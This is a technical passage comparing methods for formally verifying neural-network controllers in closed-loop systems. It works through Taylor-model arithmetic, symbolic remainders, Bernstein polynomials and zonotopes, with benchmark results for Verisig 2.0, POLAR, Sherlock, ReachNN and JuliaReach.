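The box also discards all dependence between the state variables. For example, the points (y, y + 0.1z), with y and z in [-1, 1], form a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.4. The smallest box around it is 2 wide and 2.2 high, so its area is 4.4, eleven times as large. The loss is worse for a controller that responds to the difference between the two variables, as the cruise controller does with the speeds of the two cars. The difference is at most 0.1 inside the parallelogram but can reach 2.1 inside the box.

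Classical shrink wrapping would keep the parallelogram's shape. With a remainder of ±0.02 on both variables, the true set has an area of 0.57. The classical method gives an area of 0.78, Bünger's separate factors give 0.57 and the box gives 4.57.

The box has an advantage when the parallelogram is extremely thin. If the coefficient of z is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the classical factor is 41 and stretches the first variable's range from ±1.02 to ±41, while a box keeps it at ±1.02.

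Each reset also discards the polynomial relation between the current state and the initial state it came from. Afterwards, z only marks a position in the current box. The enclosure can still be used to prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, but not to determine which initial states lead to a particular part of the enclosure.

### Verisig 2.0 against its predecessor

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on ten benchmarks with seventeen network settings. It proved the required property in sixteen of them, and the earlier Taylor model version in eleven. The next table shows the settings that differ most, along with two where the earlier version did about as well or better. "Unknown" means that the approximation error was too large for a proof:

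| Benchmark | Hidden layers × neurons | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 1,063 s | 196 s | 51 s |
| B5, tanh | 3 × 100 | Unknown | 168 s | 48 s |
| Cruise control (ACC) | 3 × 20 | Unknown | 1,512 s | 529 s |
| Racing car (F1/10) | 2 × 64 | 52,021 s | 3,654 s | 3,411 s |
| Mountain Car, small | 2 × 16 | 33 s | 52 s | 48 s |
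| Mountain Car, large | 2 × 200 | Unknown | 4,311 s | 1,241 s |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 703 s | 697 s | 636 s |

The headline speed-up of 21 comes from the sigmoid version of B5, a polynomial system with three state variables, but it compares Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores with a tool that can't run in parallel. On one core, Verisig 2.0 was 5.4 times as fast as that tool. Parallel computing helps most with wide networks, because Verisig 2.0 can process all neurons in a layer at the same time. It cut the time by 71% for the large Mountain Car network, but by only 7% for the racing car.

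The racing car shows the largest single-core speedup, a factor of 14. Its controller reads 21 laser distance measurements. A wide enclosure can leave it unclear which wall a laser beam hits, and the tool must then analyse each possibility separately. Tighter enclosures probably saved time by reducing the number of cases, in addition to any time saved inside the network.

Verisig 2.0 was slower on the small Mountain Car network. Ivanov and colleagues explain that analyzing the plant takes up most of the computing time there, so improvements to the network analysis have little effect.

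The earlier version had proved that the cars in the same cruise control system keep a safe distance, taking about 25 minutes per piece. The new test requires the system to reach a goal region of only 0.06 by 0.14, which leaves much less room for conservatism.

The comparison also included ReachNN*, which fits polynomials to samples of the network's output and runs on a graphics processor. On one benchmark with four state variables, it took 13,402 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 50 seconds on 40 cores. ReachNN* was the faster of the two on the sigmoid version of B5, at 31 seconds.

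Ivanov and colleagues also plotted the remainder of the car's position in Mountain Car for networks of different sizes, and it grew considerably faster with larger networks. They warn that this growth is hard to interpret because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets. The resets make the plot harder still to interpret, since each one returns the remainder to zero but keeps its error in the box.

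Ivanov and colleagues report no runs with only preconditioning or only shrink wrapping switched on, so the tests don't separate the effects of the two. They attribute the improvement on cruise control mainly to preconditioning, because the set of inputs is larger there, and cite B1, a benchmark with two state variables, as showing the benefit of shrink wrapping. Since recombining the models after every layer can widen the remainders, the box reset may account for much of the improvement.

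## POLAR: truncated composition and symbolic remainders inside the network

Verisig 2.0 resets its Taylor models when their remainders grow too large, and each reset discards their dependence on the initial state x₀. POLAR does no resets and keeps every Taylor model in the network as a polynomial in x₀, so it has to slow remainder growth in other ways. It chooses between two polynomials for each neuron and encloses the errors in a box only at the end of the network.

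### One layer at a time

A layer receives one Taylor model from each neuron of the previous layer. Write them together as (p, I), with W for the layer's weights and B for its biases. Huang and colleagues process the layer in three steps:

1. Compute the weighted sums (Wp + B, WI). This doesn't change the degree.
2. For each neuron, bound the weighted sum by an interval [a, b]. Build a polynomial pσ in one variable that approximates the activation function on [a, b], with an interval Iσ that contains its error.
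3. Substitute the weighted sum into pσ, using order k arithmetic, and add Iσ.

The result is the input to the next layer. The weighted sum alone can enlarge the remainders a lot. If a neuron has 64 inputs with remainders of ±0.001 and weights of size 0.5, its weighted sum has a remainder of ±0.032.

The third step is the truncated composition that Flow* also uses for the plant, so every layer returns polynomials of degree at most k. Suppose two tanh neurons follow each other with a weight of 1, the input x lies in [-0.5, 0.5] and k is 3. The first neuron returns

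(x - x³/3, [-0.004, 0.004]).

Substituting the first neuron's output into z - z³/3 for the second neuron gives a polynomial of degree 9. The tool keeps x - 2x³/3 and moves the terms in x⁵, x⁷ and x⁹ into the remainder, which grows to about ±0.022. Half of that comes from the three terms it moved, and the rest from the first neuron's error and the approximation error of the second tanh. Each further neuron would again return a cubic, with a wider remainder than the one before.

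The number of neurons doesn't affect the size of each polynomial either, because the only variables are those of the initial state. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and order 4, each polynomial has at most 1,820 terms, whether the network has 20 neurons or 2,000. In the first Verisig, by contrast, each neuron added its own variables.

### Taylor and Bernstein polynomials

For a smooth activation function, POLAR can use the Taylor polynomial around the middle of [a, b], with Lagrange's formula for the error. This works well when the range is narrow. The alternative is a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only the function's values:

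pσ(z) = Σ σ(a + s(b - a)/k) · C(k, s) · (z - a)ˢ(b - z)ᵏ⁻ˢ / (b - a)ᵏ, for s from 0 to k.

This is a weighted average of k + 1 values of σ, taken at equally spaced points from a to b. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest sampled values. Huang and colleagues write that the polynomial equals σ at k + 1 points, but the formula guarantees this only at a and b.

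The Bernstein polynomial is much more accurate than the Taylor polynomial on wide ranges. On [-2, 2], the order 3 Taylor polynomial of tanh is off by up to 1.6, while the Bernstein polynomial is off by at most about 0.21 at order 3 and 0.16 at order 5.

For narrow ranges, the Taylor polynomial usually has a smaller error than the Bernstein polynomial, because halving the range divides the error by about 16 for an order 3 Taylor polynomial but only by about four for a Bernstein polynomial.

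The tool also has to prove a bound on the Bernstein polynomial's error. It divides [a, b] into m equal pieces and computes the difference between pσ and σ at the midpoint of each. It then takes the largest difference and adds L(b - a)/m, where L is a limit on how steep σ can be on [a, b]. The added term covers the points between midpoints. Every point is within (b - a)/(2m) of a midpoint, and pσ is never steeper than L either, so the difference can change by at most 2L · (b - a)/(2m) over that distance. Using more pieces makes the added term smaller but takes longer.

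### An enclosure for ReLU

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no Taylor polynomial on a range that includes zero in its interior. Sampling the error of its Bernstein polynomial works but wastes accuracy, and Wang and colleagues replaced it in POLAR-Express with a direct formula. It distinguishes three cases for a neuron whose input lies in [a, b]:

- If a ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the input unchanged, and the tool returns (z, [0, 0]).
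- If b ≤ 0, ReLU returns zero, and so does the tool, again without error.
- If zero lies strictly between a and b, the tool computes the Bernstein polynomial p and returns (p(z) - p(0)/2, [-p(0)/2, p(0)/2]).

The third case relies on ReLU being convex. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, so the error p(z) - ReLU(z) is never negative. The polynomial is also convex, with a slope between 0 and 1. Since ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, the error can only rise up to zero and fall after it, so its maximum is p(0). Moving the polynomial down by p(0)/2 centres the error, and a remainder of ±p(0)/2 is then enough.

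On [-1, 1] at order 2, the Bernstein polynomial is (1 + z)²/4, and p(0) is 0.25. The Taylor model is

((1 + z)²/4 - 0.125, [-0.125, 0.125]).

With 100 samples, the general method would give an interval of about ±0.265, more than twice as wide. This interval is symmetric around p, although the true error lies on only one side.

A higher order helps little here. The remainder is ±0.094 at order 4 and still ±0.068 at order 8, because a polynomial of moderate degree can only round off the ReLU's corner. Neurons whose inputs stay on one side of zero cause no error, so a narrower enclosure can also remove ReLU errors by moving neurons out of the third case, where the input range crosses zero.

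### Why POLAR chooses after composing

Of two polynomials, the one with the narrower error interval is not always the better choice. Huang and colleagues show this with a sigmoid neuron whose input is the Taylor model (0.1y - 0.1y², [-0.1, 0.1]), with y in [-1, 1] and order 3. The first polynomial is the Taylor polynomial around zero, and the second has the coefficients of the order 3 Bernstein polynomial on [-0.3, 0.3].

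| | Taylor | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.5 + 0.25z - 0.02083z³ | 0.5 + 0.24855z - 0.004583z³ |
| Error interval | [-0.000079, 0.000192] | [-0.000242, 0.000242] |
| Published remainder after composition | [-0.0466, 0.0477] | [-0.0253, 0.0253] |
| Recomputed remainder | [-0.0255, 0.0257] | [-0.0252, 0.0252] |

The Taylor polynomial has the narrower error interval, but its remainder after composition is wider because the incoming remainder of ±0.1 is hundreds of times as wide as either error interval. Each polynomial multiplies the incoming remainder by roughly its slope, so the slightly flatter Bernstein polynomial produces a narrower result. The Bernstein polynomial also has a much smaller cubic coefficient, which reduces the error from cubing an uncertain input.

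However, the published gap is too large. Applying the order 3 product rule to the printed polynomials gives the last row of the table, which closely matches the published result for the Bernstein polynomial but not for the Taylor polynomial. The Taylor polynomial's slope never exceeds 0.25, so an input error of 0.1 can change its value by at most 0.025, and the other sources of error are far too small to make up the difference. The published interval is probably a mistake, and Wang and colleagues repeat it in 2023. The conclusion still holds, but the Taylor remainder is only about 2% wider than the Bernstein remainder, not almost twice as wide.

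If the incoming remainder were zero, the order would reverse, with composed remainders about 0.00048 wide for the Taylor polynomial and 0.00053 for the Bernstein polynomial. The better choice depends on the incoming remainder, which the two error intervals don't reflect, so POLAR composes both polynomials with the neuron's input and keeps the result with the narrower remainder. In principle, this doubles the number of compositions.

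### Symbolic remainders across layers

Choosing a good polynomial limits each neuron's error, but errors can still grow as they pass through the weights of later layers. To limit this growth, Huang and colleagues adapt the symbolic remainders that Chen and Sankaranarayanan introduced for the plant.

Let e be the unknown error in the layer's input, somewhere in I. Split the activation polynomials into their linear terms, collected in a matrix Q, and everything else, R. Each activation function acts on a single neuron, so Q has entries only on its diagonal. The layer's output is

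QWp + QB + QWe + R(W(p + e) + B) + Iσ.

The third term, QWe, is the old error after a linear map. POLAR stores the matrix QW and the interval I separately instead of multiplying them out. It evaluates the rest with ordinary Taylor model arithmetic, which gives a polynomial and a new interval J. This interval encloses the terms above degree k, the activation error Iσ and the old error's effect on R.

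With Φᵢ = QᵢWᵢ for layer i, the error after three layers is

J₃ + Φ₃J₂ + Φ₃Φ₂J₁ + Φ₃Φ₂Φ₁I₁,

where I₁ is the remainder of the network's input. This has the same form as the error after several time steps of the plant, with layers in place of time steps.

A pair of neurons shows the gain. Suppose the weights of every layer are (2, 2) for one neuron and (2, -2) for the other, and each sigmoid has a slope of 0.25. Then

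Φ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, -0.5]].

An initial error of ±0.01 in both inputs stays at ±0.01 if the tool boxes it after every layer, because the absolute values in each row add up to 1. But Φ² is half the identity matrix, so the true error is at most ±0.005 after two layers and ±0.0025 after four. Wide layers leave more room for cancellation. If all weights have the same size and random signs, boxing between two layers of 64 neurons gives an error about ten times as wide as boxing only after the second. Trained weights aren't random, so the factor of ten only indicates the scale.

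The method keeps errors symbolic only where they pass through the linear part of the polynomial. In the sigmoid example with the Taylor polynomial, the linear part carries ±0.025 of the old error's total of about ±0.0255. For a neuron in the curved part of the sigmoid, the choice of coordinates matters, as it does in the plant. Around an input of 2, the order 2 Taylor polynomial has a linear coefficient of 0.105 in powers of z - 2, but 0.265 in powers of z. If the tool uses powers of z and boxes the quadratic part, an error can grow to four times its proper size.

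### When the tool boxes everything

POLAR keeps the same two lists of matrices and intervals as the plant method, with one entry per layer instead of one per time step. At each layer it also computes a box for the current error to bound the inputs of the next activation functions. It replaces the whole sum with an interval only after the last layer.

Because each layer updates every stored matrix, the total work grows quadratically with the number of layers, rather than linearly as it does without symbolic remainders. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer needs 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 matrix products per control step, and one with ten hidden layers needs 55. This extra work is small for typical controllers. With 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, the six products take about 390,000 multiplications. That is less than an eighth of the work of multiplying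 two dense order 4 polynomials in 12 variables, and the tool performs at least one polynomial multiplication for almost every neuron.

Boxing at the output causes a more serious loss of accuracy. It discards the product of all the Φᵢ, which describes how an error in the state affects the control value, so the errors in the state and the control value add up in the plant instead of partly cancelling.

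The published algorithms don't carry symbolic remainders from one control step to the next. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both call a flowpipe method for the plant, take the enclosure at the end of the control step and restart the network analysis with empty lists. Flow* can store matrices across its own time steps, but neither group states whether POLAR uses this feature for the plant. In their 2024 guide to POLAR-Express, Yang, Zhan and colleagues describe symbolic remainders only for the network's output, and their example program has a single setting for them. Even if Flow* does use symbolic remainders within the plant, the connection between the state's error and the control value's error is already lost.

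### Tests on a quadrotor

Huang and colleagues measured what each technique contributes on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three control inputs. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. They analysed 50 control steps with orders 2, 3 and 4 and four initial set sizes, and recorded the remainder width of one state variable, x₃, at the last step.

Each entry in the table gives this width in units of 10⁻⁴, followed by the computing time on one core of a 2.9 GHz desktop processor. A dash means the tool couldn't complete the 50 steps.

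| Radius | Order | Taylor only | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.5, 229 s | 1.3, 233 s | 6.8, 228 s | 1.2, 231 s |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5.2, 273 s | 0.65, 251 s | 5.0, 274 s | 0.65, 251 s |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.9, 332 s | 0.62, 270 s | 4.7, 336 s | 0.62, 270 s |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 23, 319 s | 100, 325 s | 11, 289 s |
| 0.1 | 3 | 18, 352 s | 2.2, 287 s | 17, 349 s | 2.2, 287 s |
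| 0.1 | 4 | 16, 431 s | 1.9, 304 s | 15, 427 s | 1.9, 304 s |
| 0.2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 3 | 90, 721 s | 19, 412 s | 78, 670 s | 16, 394 s |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50, 761 s | 9.2, 403 s | 47, 728 s | 8.1, 396 s |
| 0.4 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 370, 1,533 s |

At radius 0.1 and order 3, symbolic remainders cut the width from 1.8·10⁻³ to 2.2·10⁻⁴, a factor of eight. They also cut the time from 352 to 287 seconds, despite requiring extra matrix products. Huang and colleagues explain that tighter enclosures leave a smaller set of states to analyse in later steps. At radius 0.2 and the same order, symbolic remainders cut the time by 43%.

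Raising the order from 3 to 4 at radius 0.1 helps far less. Without symbolic remainders, the width falls by 11% and the time rises by 22%. With them, the width falls by 14% and the time rises by 6%. Most of the error in these runs evidently comes from sources other than cutting terms at order 3, so keeping more terms can't remove it.

This changes as the initial set grows. At radius 0.2, going from order 3 to order 4 with symbolic remainders on roughly halves the remainder and takes almost no extra time, because terms above degree 3 are no longer negligible on a larger set. Symbolic remainders also become less effective, narrowing the remainder at order 3 by a factor of 4.7 instead of 8. This fits the way they work, since a larger set makes the unprotected nonlinear part larger.

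At radius 0.4, only order 4 with both techniques completes the 50 steps. The remainder is 46 times as wide as at radius 0.2, although the initial set is only twice as wide in each direction. The table doesn't include higher orders, so we can't tell from it whether order 5 or 6 would have made one of the techniques unnecessary.

Bernstein polynomials make a smaller difference in most runs. At radius 0.1 and order 3, they reduce the remainder by about 6% when used without symbolic remainders. With symbolic remainders on, they don't reduce it at all. The remainders are already so narrow that the Taylor polynomial gives the better result for every neuron, so POLAR never chooses a Bernstein polynomial.

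Bernstein polynomials can still matter when the tool uses them for only a few neurons. Over 50 control steps, the tool passes through 9,600 hidden neurons. At radius 0.1 and order 2, it chose the Bernstein polynomial for 4.8% of them, which halved the remainder even with symbolic remainders on. At radius 0.2 and order 4, it did so for only 0.07%, about seven neurons, and the remainder still fell by 12%. At radius 0.4, it needed Bernstein polynomials for about 312 neurons to finish.

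At radius 0.1 and order 3, the runs with and without Bernstein polynomials both took 287 seconds, even though trying two polynomials per neuron should add work. The tool never chose a Bernstein polynomial there, so a tighter enclosure can't have offset the extra work. Either the additional compositions took a small part of the total time, or the program avoids some of them.

All these runs use one trained network, and the widths measure one variable's remainder, not how far the whole enclosure exceeds the true set. In other tests on the quadrotor, Huang and colleagues varied the network from two to five hidden layers and from 64 to 200 neurons per layer, with the radius fixed at 0.05. POLAR proved in every case that the quadrotor reaches its target. They report that computing time scaled well with network size but rose rapidly with the size of the initial set.

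The length of the time step also affects the running time. On a benchmark with two state variables, POLAR took 12 to 20 seconds, depending on the network, with settings chosen to match those of other tools. With order 4 and a single time step per control step, it took half a second.

### What POLAR-Express changed

POLAR-Express (2023) keeps POLAR's truncated composition, symbolic remainders and choice between polynomials. It adds the ReLU enclosure with error p(0)/2 and can process the neurons of a layer in parallel.

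Wang and colleagues tested the new enclosure on the polynomial benchmark B5, using a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With the same settings, the time fell from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds, and the flowpipes became tighter. The speedup comes from the enclosure rather than parallel computing, since they also report 1.8 seconds for a single thread on this network.

Parallel computing helps mainly with large problems. The next table gives separate times for the network and the plant, measured on a processor with six cores:

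| Benchmark | Hidden layers × neurons | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant, 1 thread | Plant, 12 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 3 × 64 | 809 s | 317 s | 198 s | 213 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 64 | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 29.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 10.1 s | 8.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| B5, ReLU | 3 × 100 | 1.8 s | 2.4 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
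| B1, ReLU | 2 × 20 | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s | 0.08 s |

On the quadrotor, twelve threads made the network analysis 2.6 times as fast. But the plant analysis doesn't run in parallel, so the total time fell only from 1,007 to 529 seconds. In the docking benchmark, the plant analysis takes more than half of the total time even on one thread. On the two ReLU benchmarks, starting and coordinating the threads took more time than they saved.

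For networks without ReLU, the single-threaded version is identical to POLAR, so a better algorithm can't explain why the quadrotor's time fell from 1,533 seconds in the earlier test to 1,007 seconds. The two papers used different computers, and their settings may also have differed.

Wang and colleagues also handle piecewise calculations, such as lookup tables, between the plant and the network. Each formula applies only where certain inequalities hold, and the tool has to intersect the Taylor model with that region. The exact intersection is generally not a Taylor model, so the tool shrinks the box of polynomial variables as far as the inequalities allow. This keeps every state in the region and usually some outside it.

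The 2024 guide describes the same propagation method and still builds on Flow*'s Taylor model library. Its example program sets the order of the Bernstein polynomials to 4 and, separately, the order of the Taylor models to 6. A low Bernstein order reduces the number of multiplications in each composition, and a higher Taylor model order keeps more of the dependence on the initial state.

The guide also reports a new use of POLAR-Express, on a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles with a neural network. While the robot drives, the tool computes an enclosure of the positions it could reach under the network's control in the next 30 steps. If the enclosure touches an obstacle, a backup controller steers until the network's predicted path is clear again. Here a wide remainder makes the robot switch to the backup controller unnecessarily, rather than leaving a proof unfinished. Yang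 and colleagues still list systems with many state variables as an open problem for the tool, and suggest splitting such systems into smaller parts or using the structure of particular kinds of networks.

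## Alternatives to composing polynomials layer by layer

For two tanh neurons in a row, POLAR's order 3 composition gave x - 2x³/3 with a remainder of about ±0.022 on [-0.5, 0.5]. Another cubic, 0.992x - 0.519x³, stays within 0.001 of the same network's output over that interval. It approximates the network's input-output function directly, so no error passes from the first neuron to the second. Such a bound is hard to prove for a network with several inputs and hundreds of neurons. Sherlock and ReachNN prove one in different ways, while JuliaReach does not use polynomials inside the network.

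### Sherlock: regression with a proved error

Sherlock began as a tool for bounding the outputs of ReLU networks. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, combined it with Flow*. At the start of each control step, the combined tool does the following:

1. It takes the Taylor model of the current state from Flow* and encloses its range in a box.
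2. It fits a polynomial q to the network over this box and computes an interval J such that the network's output always lies in q(x) + J.
3. It substitutes the state's Taylor model into q, using order k arithmetic, and adds J.
4. It passes the result to Flow* as the control value for the plant.

Fitting a polynomial directly to each network output makes the degree independent of network depth. Substituting an order 4 state into an order 2 fit gives degree 8 before truncation, whether the network has one hidden layer or six. The tool does this substitution once per output rather than once per neuron. The control value is still a polynomial in the same variables as the state, so their terms can partly cancel in the plant dynamics.

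The tool finds q by evaluating the network at sample points and running a least-squares regression. Ordinary least squares often gave large coefficients, which made the error bound slow to compute, so Dutta and colleagues add a penalty on coefficient size. They also fit the linear part first, then fit quadratic terms to the remaining error, and stop once the largest remaining error is small enough.

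Regression gives no guarantee about the points between the samples. Finding the exact maximum difference between a polynomial and a ReLU network is a nonlinear problem with integer variables, too large for solvers even when the network is tiny, so the tool bounds the difference in two steps. It first approximates the polynomial by linear pieces. To build each piece, it picks a point, takes the tangent plane there, and grows a box around the point for as long as the plane stays within a tolerance ε of the polynomial. It repeats this until the boxes cover the set. Both functions are then piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can bound the difference between them. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, which indicates which side of the ReLU's corner the input is on, and another for each linear piece. The final error interval is the program's bound plus ε.

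One of the test systems is TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. It has four state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. On a box 0.1 wide in each direction, the fit is

0.62 + 1.01x₀ + 0.54x₁ - 0.69x₂ - 2.1x₃,

plus ten quadratic terms, with an error of ±0.0178. The quadratic terms together never exceed about 0.0011, so a straight-line fit would have done nearly as well here. The linear terms vary by ±0.217 over the box, and the error is about 8% of that. Everything else about the control value's dependence on the state survives.

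Dutta and colleagues used order 2 fits in all ten of their main tests. On nine systems with two to four state variables, the analysis took between 6.5 and 57 seconds on a laptop. The tenth, a unicycle model of a car, took 1,081 seconds, but Flow* used 98% of that on the plant. For comparison, they connected Flow* to Sherlock's plain output ranges, but this failed on all ten. On TORA, starting from a box only 0.01 wide, the plain ranges failed after two control steps, while the polynomial fits worked for all twenty.

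Depth and width still matter for the error bound because every neuron adds an integer variable. In a test with 500 neurons in two hidden layers, the error computation took 93% of the time. The regression took at most 2.7% of the time in all ten tests.

The fit also gets worse as the set grows. The largest error in any control step was 0.66 for a system whose initial set was 0.4 wide, compared with 0.000068 for another whose initial set was 0.1 wide. The systems and networks differ, but Dutta and colleagues also list large initial sets as a limitation, because such sets require either a higher-degree polynomial or a wider error interval. They also had trouble with trajectories that move apart before they converge. Their largest example, a quadrotor with 17 state variables, started from a box at most 0.01 wide.

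According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), later versions of Verisig adopted Sherlock's idea of passing a polynomial to the plant but went back to approximating individual neurons.

### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials over a grid

Sherlock's integer program relies on ReLU, so other activations first need a piecewise linear approximation. ReachNN needs only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the network can be. It fits a Bernstein polynomial to the whole network. The weights in this polynomial are products of the one-variable weights that POLAR later applied to single activations.

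A polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs needs the network's value at d + 1 positions along every axis, or (d + 1)ⁿ points in total. It can also have that many terms:

| Degree in each input | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 729 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 | 244,140,625 |

A regression polynomial of total degree 2 in 12 inputs has only 91 coefficients and can be fitted to any larger number of samples. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 for the racing car's 21 laser measurements would need more than ten billion network evaluations at every control step.

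The error bound needs a second, much finer grid. As in POLAR, the tool adds a margin to the largest sampled error to cover the gaps between samples. For the two tanh neurons, 1,000 samples on [-0.5, 0.5] give a margin of 0.001. Keeping the same spacing requires a million samples with two inputs and a trillion with four. A steeper network needs an even finer grid to keep the same margin, and a layer-by-layer estimate of the Lipschitz constant is usually higher than the true value.

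The samples don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can evaluate many at once. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *ReachNN\** that this made the tool 7 to 422 times as fast as the original ReachNN. The two largest reported speedups, 334 and 422, come from runs that ended with a violation of the specification, not a proof. The benchmarks in this comparison have two to four state variables.

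ReachNN* can also change the controller by retraining the network to imitate the original while keeping the Lipschitz constant low. On one system with two state variables, it analyzed the original network for 12,718 seconds without reaching an answer, but proved the specification for the retrained network in 103 seconds. That figure excludes retraining, which took 245 seconds on average across the benchmarks. The proof applies only to the retrained network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy it. In this example, Fan and colleagues allowed its output to differ from the original's by a tolerance of 0.4.

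### Linear bounds on the whole network

More recent tools avoid the grid by fitting only linear functions. DiffReach uses CROWN, which works backwards from the network's output to its input. At each activation, CROWN uses an upper or a lower line, depending on whether the activation raises or lowers the output. This gives a pair of linear bounds on the whole network. Shen and Chou prefer this to propagating linear Taylor models forwards, because a forward pass chooses each neuron's approximation regardless of the layers after it.

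This method uses matrix products instead of grids or integer programs, but its error interval has to cover all the curvature. The resulting error can be small. For the two tanh neurons, the line 0.895x stays within 0.017 of the output, which is better than the order 3 composition. CROWN wouldn't generally find the best line, because it approximates each activation separately.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools in this year's competition for systems with neural controllers. One of them, CROWN-Reach, combines linear bounds of this kind with Flow*'s Taylor models. Sherlock and ReachNN did not take part.

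### JuliaReach: zonotopes for the network

A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope given by a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, gₚ. It consists of all points c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ with each ζ between -1 and 1. Multiplying by a layer's weights and adding its biases maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Only the activations need an approximation, and each one adds at most one generator and requires no polynomial multiplication.

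The plant analysis still needs Taylor models, so the tool has to convert between the two. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022) show how to do this without reducing everything to a box. Their example starts with the polynomials

0.6x₁² - 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 and 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2,

with x₁ and x₂ in [-1, 1] and no remainders. The linear terms become two generators, (-0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), without any error. The quadratic terms lie in [0, 0.6], so the tool adds 0.3 to each constant and encloses the rest in a box of ±0.3, along with any remainder. The resulting zonotope has an area of 4.84, compared with 6.72 for the smallest box around it.

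Schilling and colleagues call a zonotope structured if it consists of a linear part with one generator per dimension, plus a box. A Taylor model can't represent every zonotope exactly, but it can represent a structured one, with the linear part as its polynomial and the box as its remainder. The network's output zonotope usually has many more generators, so the tool reduces it to the structured form before converting it back to a Taylor model. The reduction can enlarge the set, but the conversion doesn't.

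The tool gives the network a zonotope but continues the plant analysis with the original Taylor model of the state, replacing only the control value. In the toy loop, the state x₀/2 + x₀³/6 would reach the network as x₀/2 with an error of ±0.023, as in the order 1 run, but the plant analysis would keep the cubic term.

Schilling and colleagues write that their approach preserves most dependencies between control cycles. It clearly preserves those among the state variables, but it may lose those between state and control. The published algorithm expresses the control value in separate variables, one per control input, and describes no connection between them and the state's variables. If there is none, the control value can't cancel any part of the state, and the toy loop's first control step would give ±0.731, as interval arithmetic did.

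### The JuliaReach experiments

The unicycle example shows a drawback of the conversion. Its controller has 500 neurons and must bring the car into a small target region after 50 control steps. From the full initial set, JuliaReach proved this for three of the four state variables and narrowly failed to prove it for the fourth. After Schilling and colleagues split the set into 24 boxes, JuliaReach proved the whole property in 93 seconds. Sherlock needed no splitting but took 526 seconds because it has to repeat its analysis for each of the two outputs.

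The other tests, all from 2022 and on one laptop, went as follows:

| Problem | States | Outputs | Control steps | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 50 | 526 s | 93 s |
| TORA | 4 | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 50 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 20 | diverged after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 20 | diverged after 169 s | 29 s |

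Zonotopes perform poorly on TORA. The network enclosures were so coarse that JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily, and it took 68 times as long as Sherlock. JuliaReach did better than Sherlock on the double pendulum, where Sherlock diverged after seven control steps even when Schilling and colleagues split every dimension into 30,000 pieces.

For the last four problems, the controllers have a ReLU added to their outputs because Sherlock requires one. The modified systems no longer meet their specifications, so the comparison on those problems covers only speed and the computed sets. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to solve every benchmark in the 2021 competition. It still uses the same algorithm in 2026.

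### Where each method puts its error

The two tanh neurons are simple enough to compare the methods by hand, with x in [-0.5, 0.5]:

| Method | Polynomial | Error | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition at order 3 | x - 2x³/3 | ±0.022 | cut terms and activation errors |
| Cubic fit to the network | 0.992x - 0.519x³ | ±0.001 | shape a cubic can't match |
| Zonotope | 0.64x | ±0.112 | linear approximation of each tanh |

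The error for the fit excludes the margin that a proof adds, which would double the error with 1,000 samples. The zonotope row uses a standard rule that takes the smallest slope of tanh on the range. The example favours the fit because it has only one input, the case where sampling needs the fewest points. With twelve inputs, truncated composition still works at order 4, but a Bernstein grid of the same degree needs 244 million points before any error bound is computed.

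A polynomial fit adds a new error at every control step, but the state's old remainder passes through the fitted polynomial only once, not through every layer. In JuliaReach, any curvature that the tool doesn't pass to the network becomes uncertainty in the control value. Splitting the initial set reduces this uncertainty quickly, because halving the set's width cuts a quadratic term to a quarter.

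Polynomial zonotopes keep the curvature. They allow products of the factors ζ, so they can represent the same polynomials as a Taylor model, and Schilling and colleagues suggest them as a next step. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses them to enclose the non-convex output sets of networks, and the competition tool CORA now does the same. The number of terms then grows again, so the tool has to reduce it.

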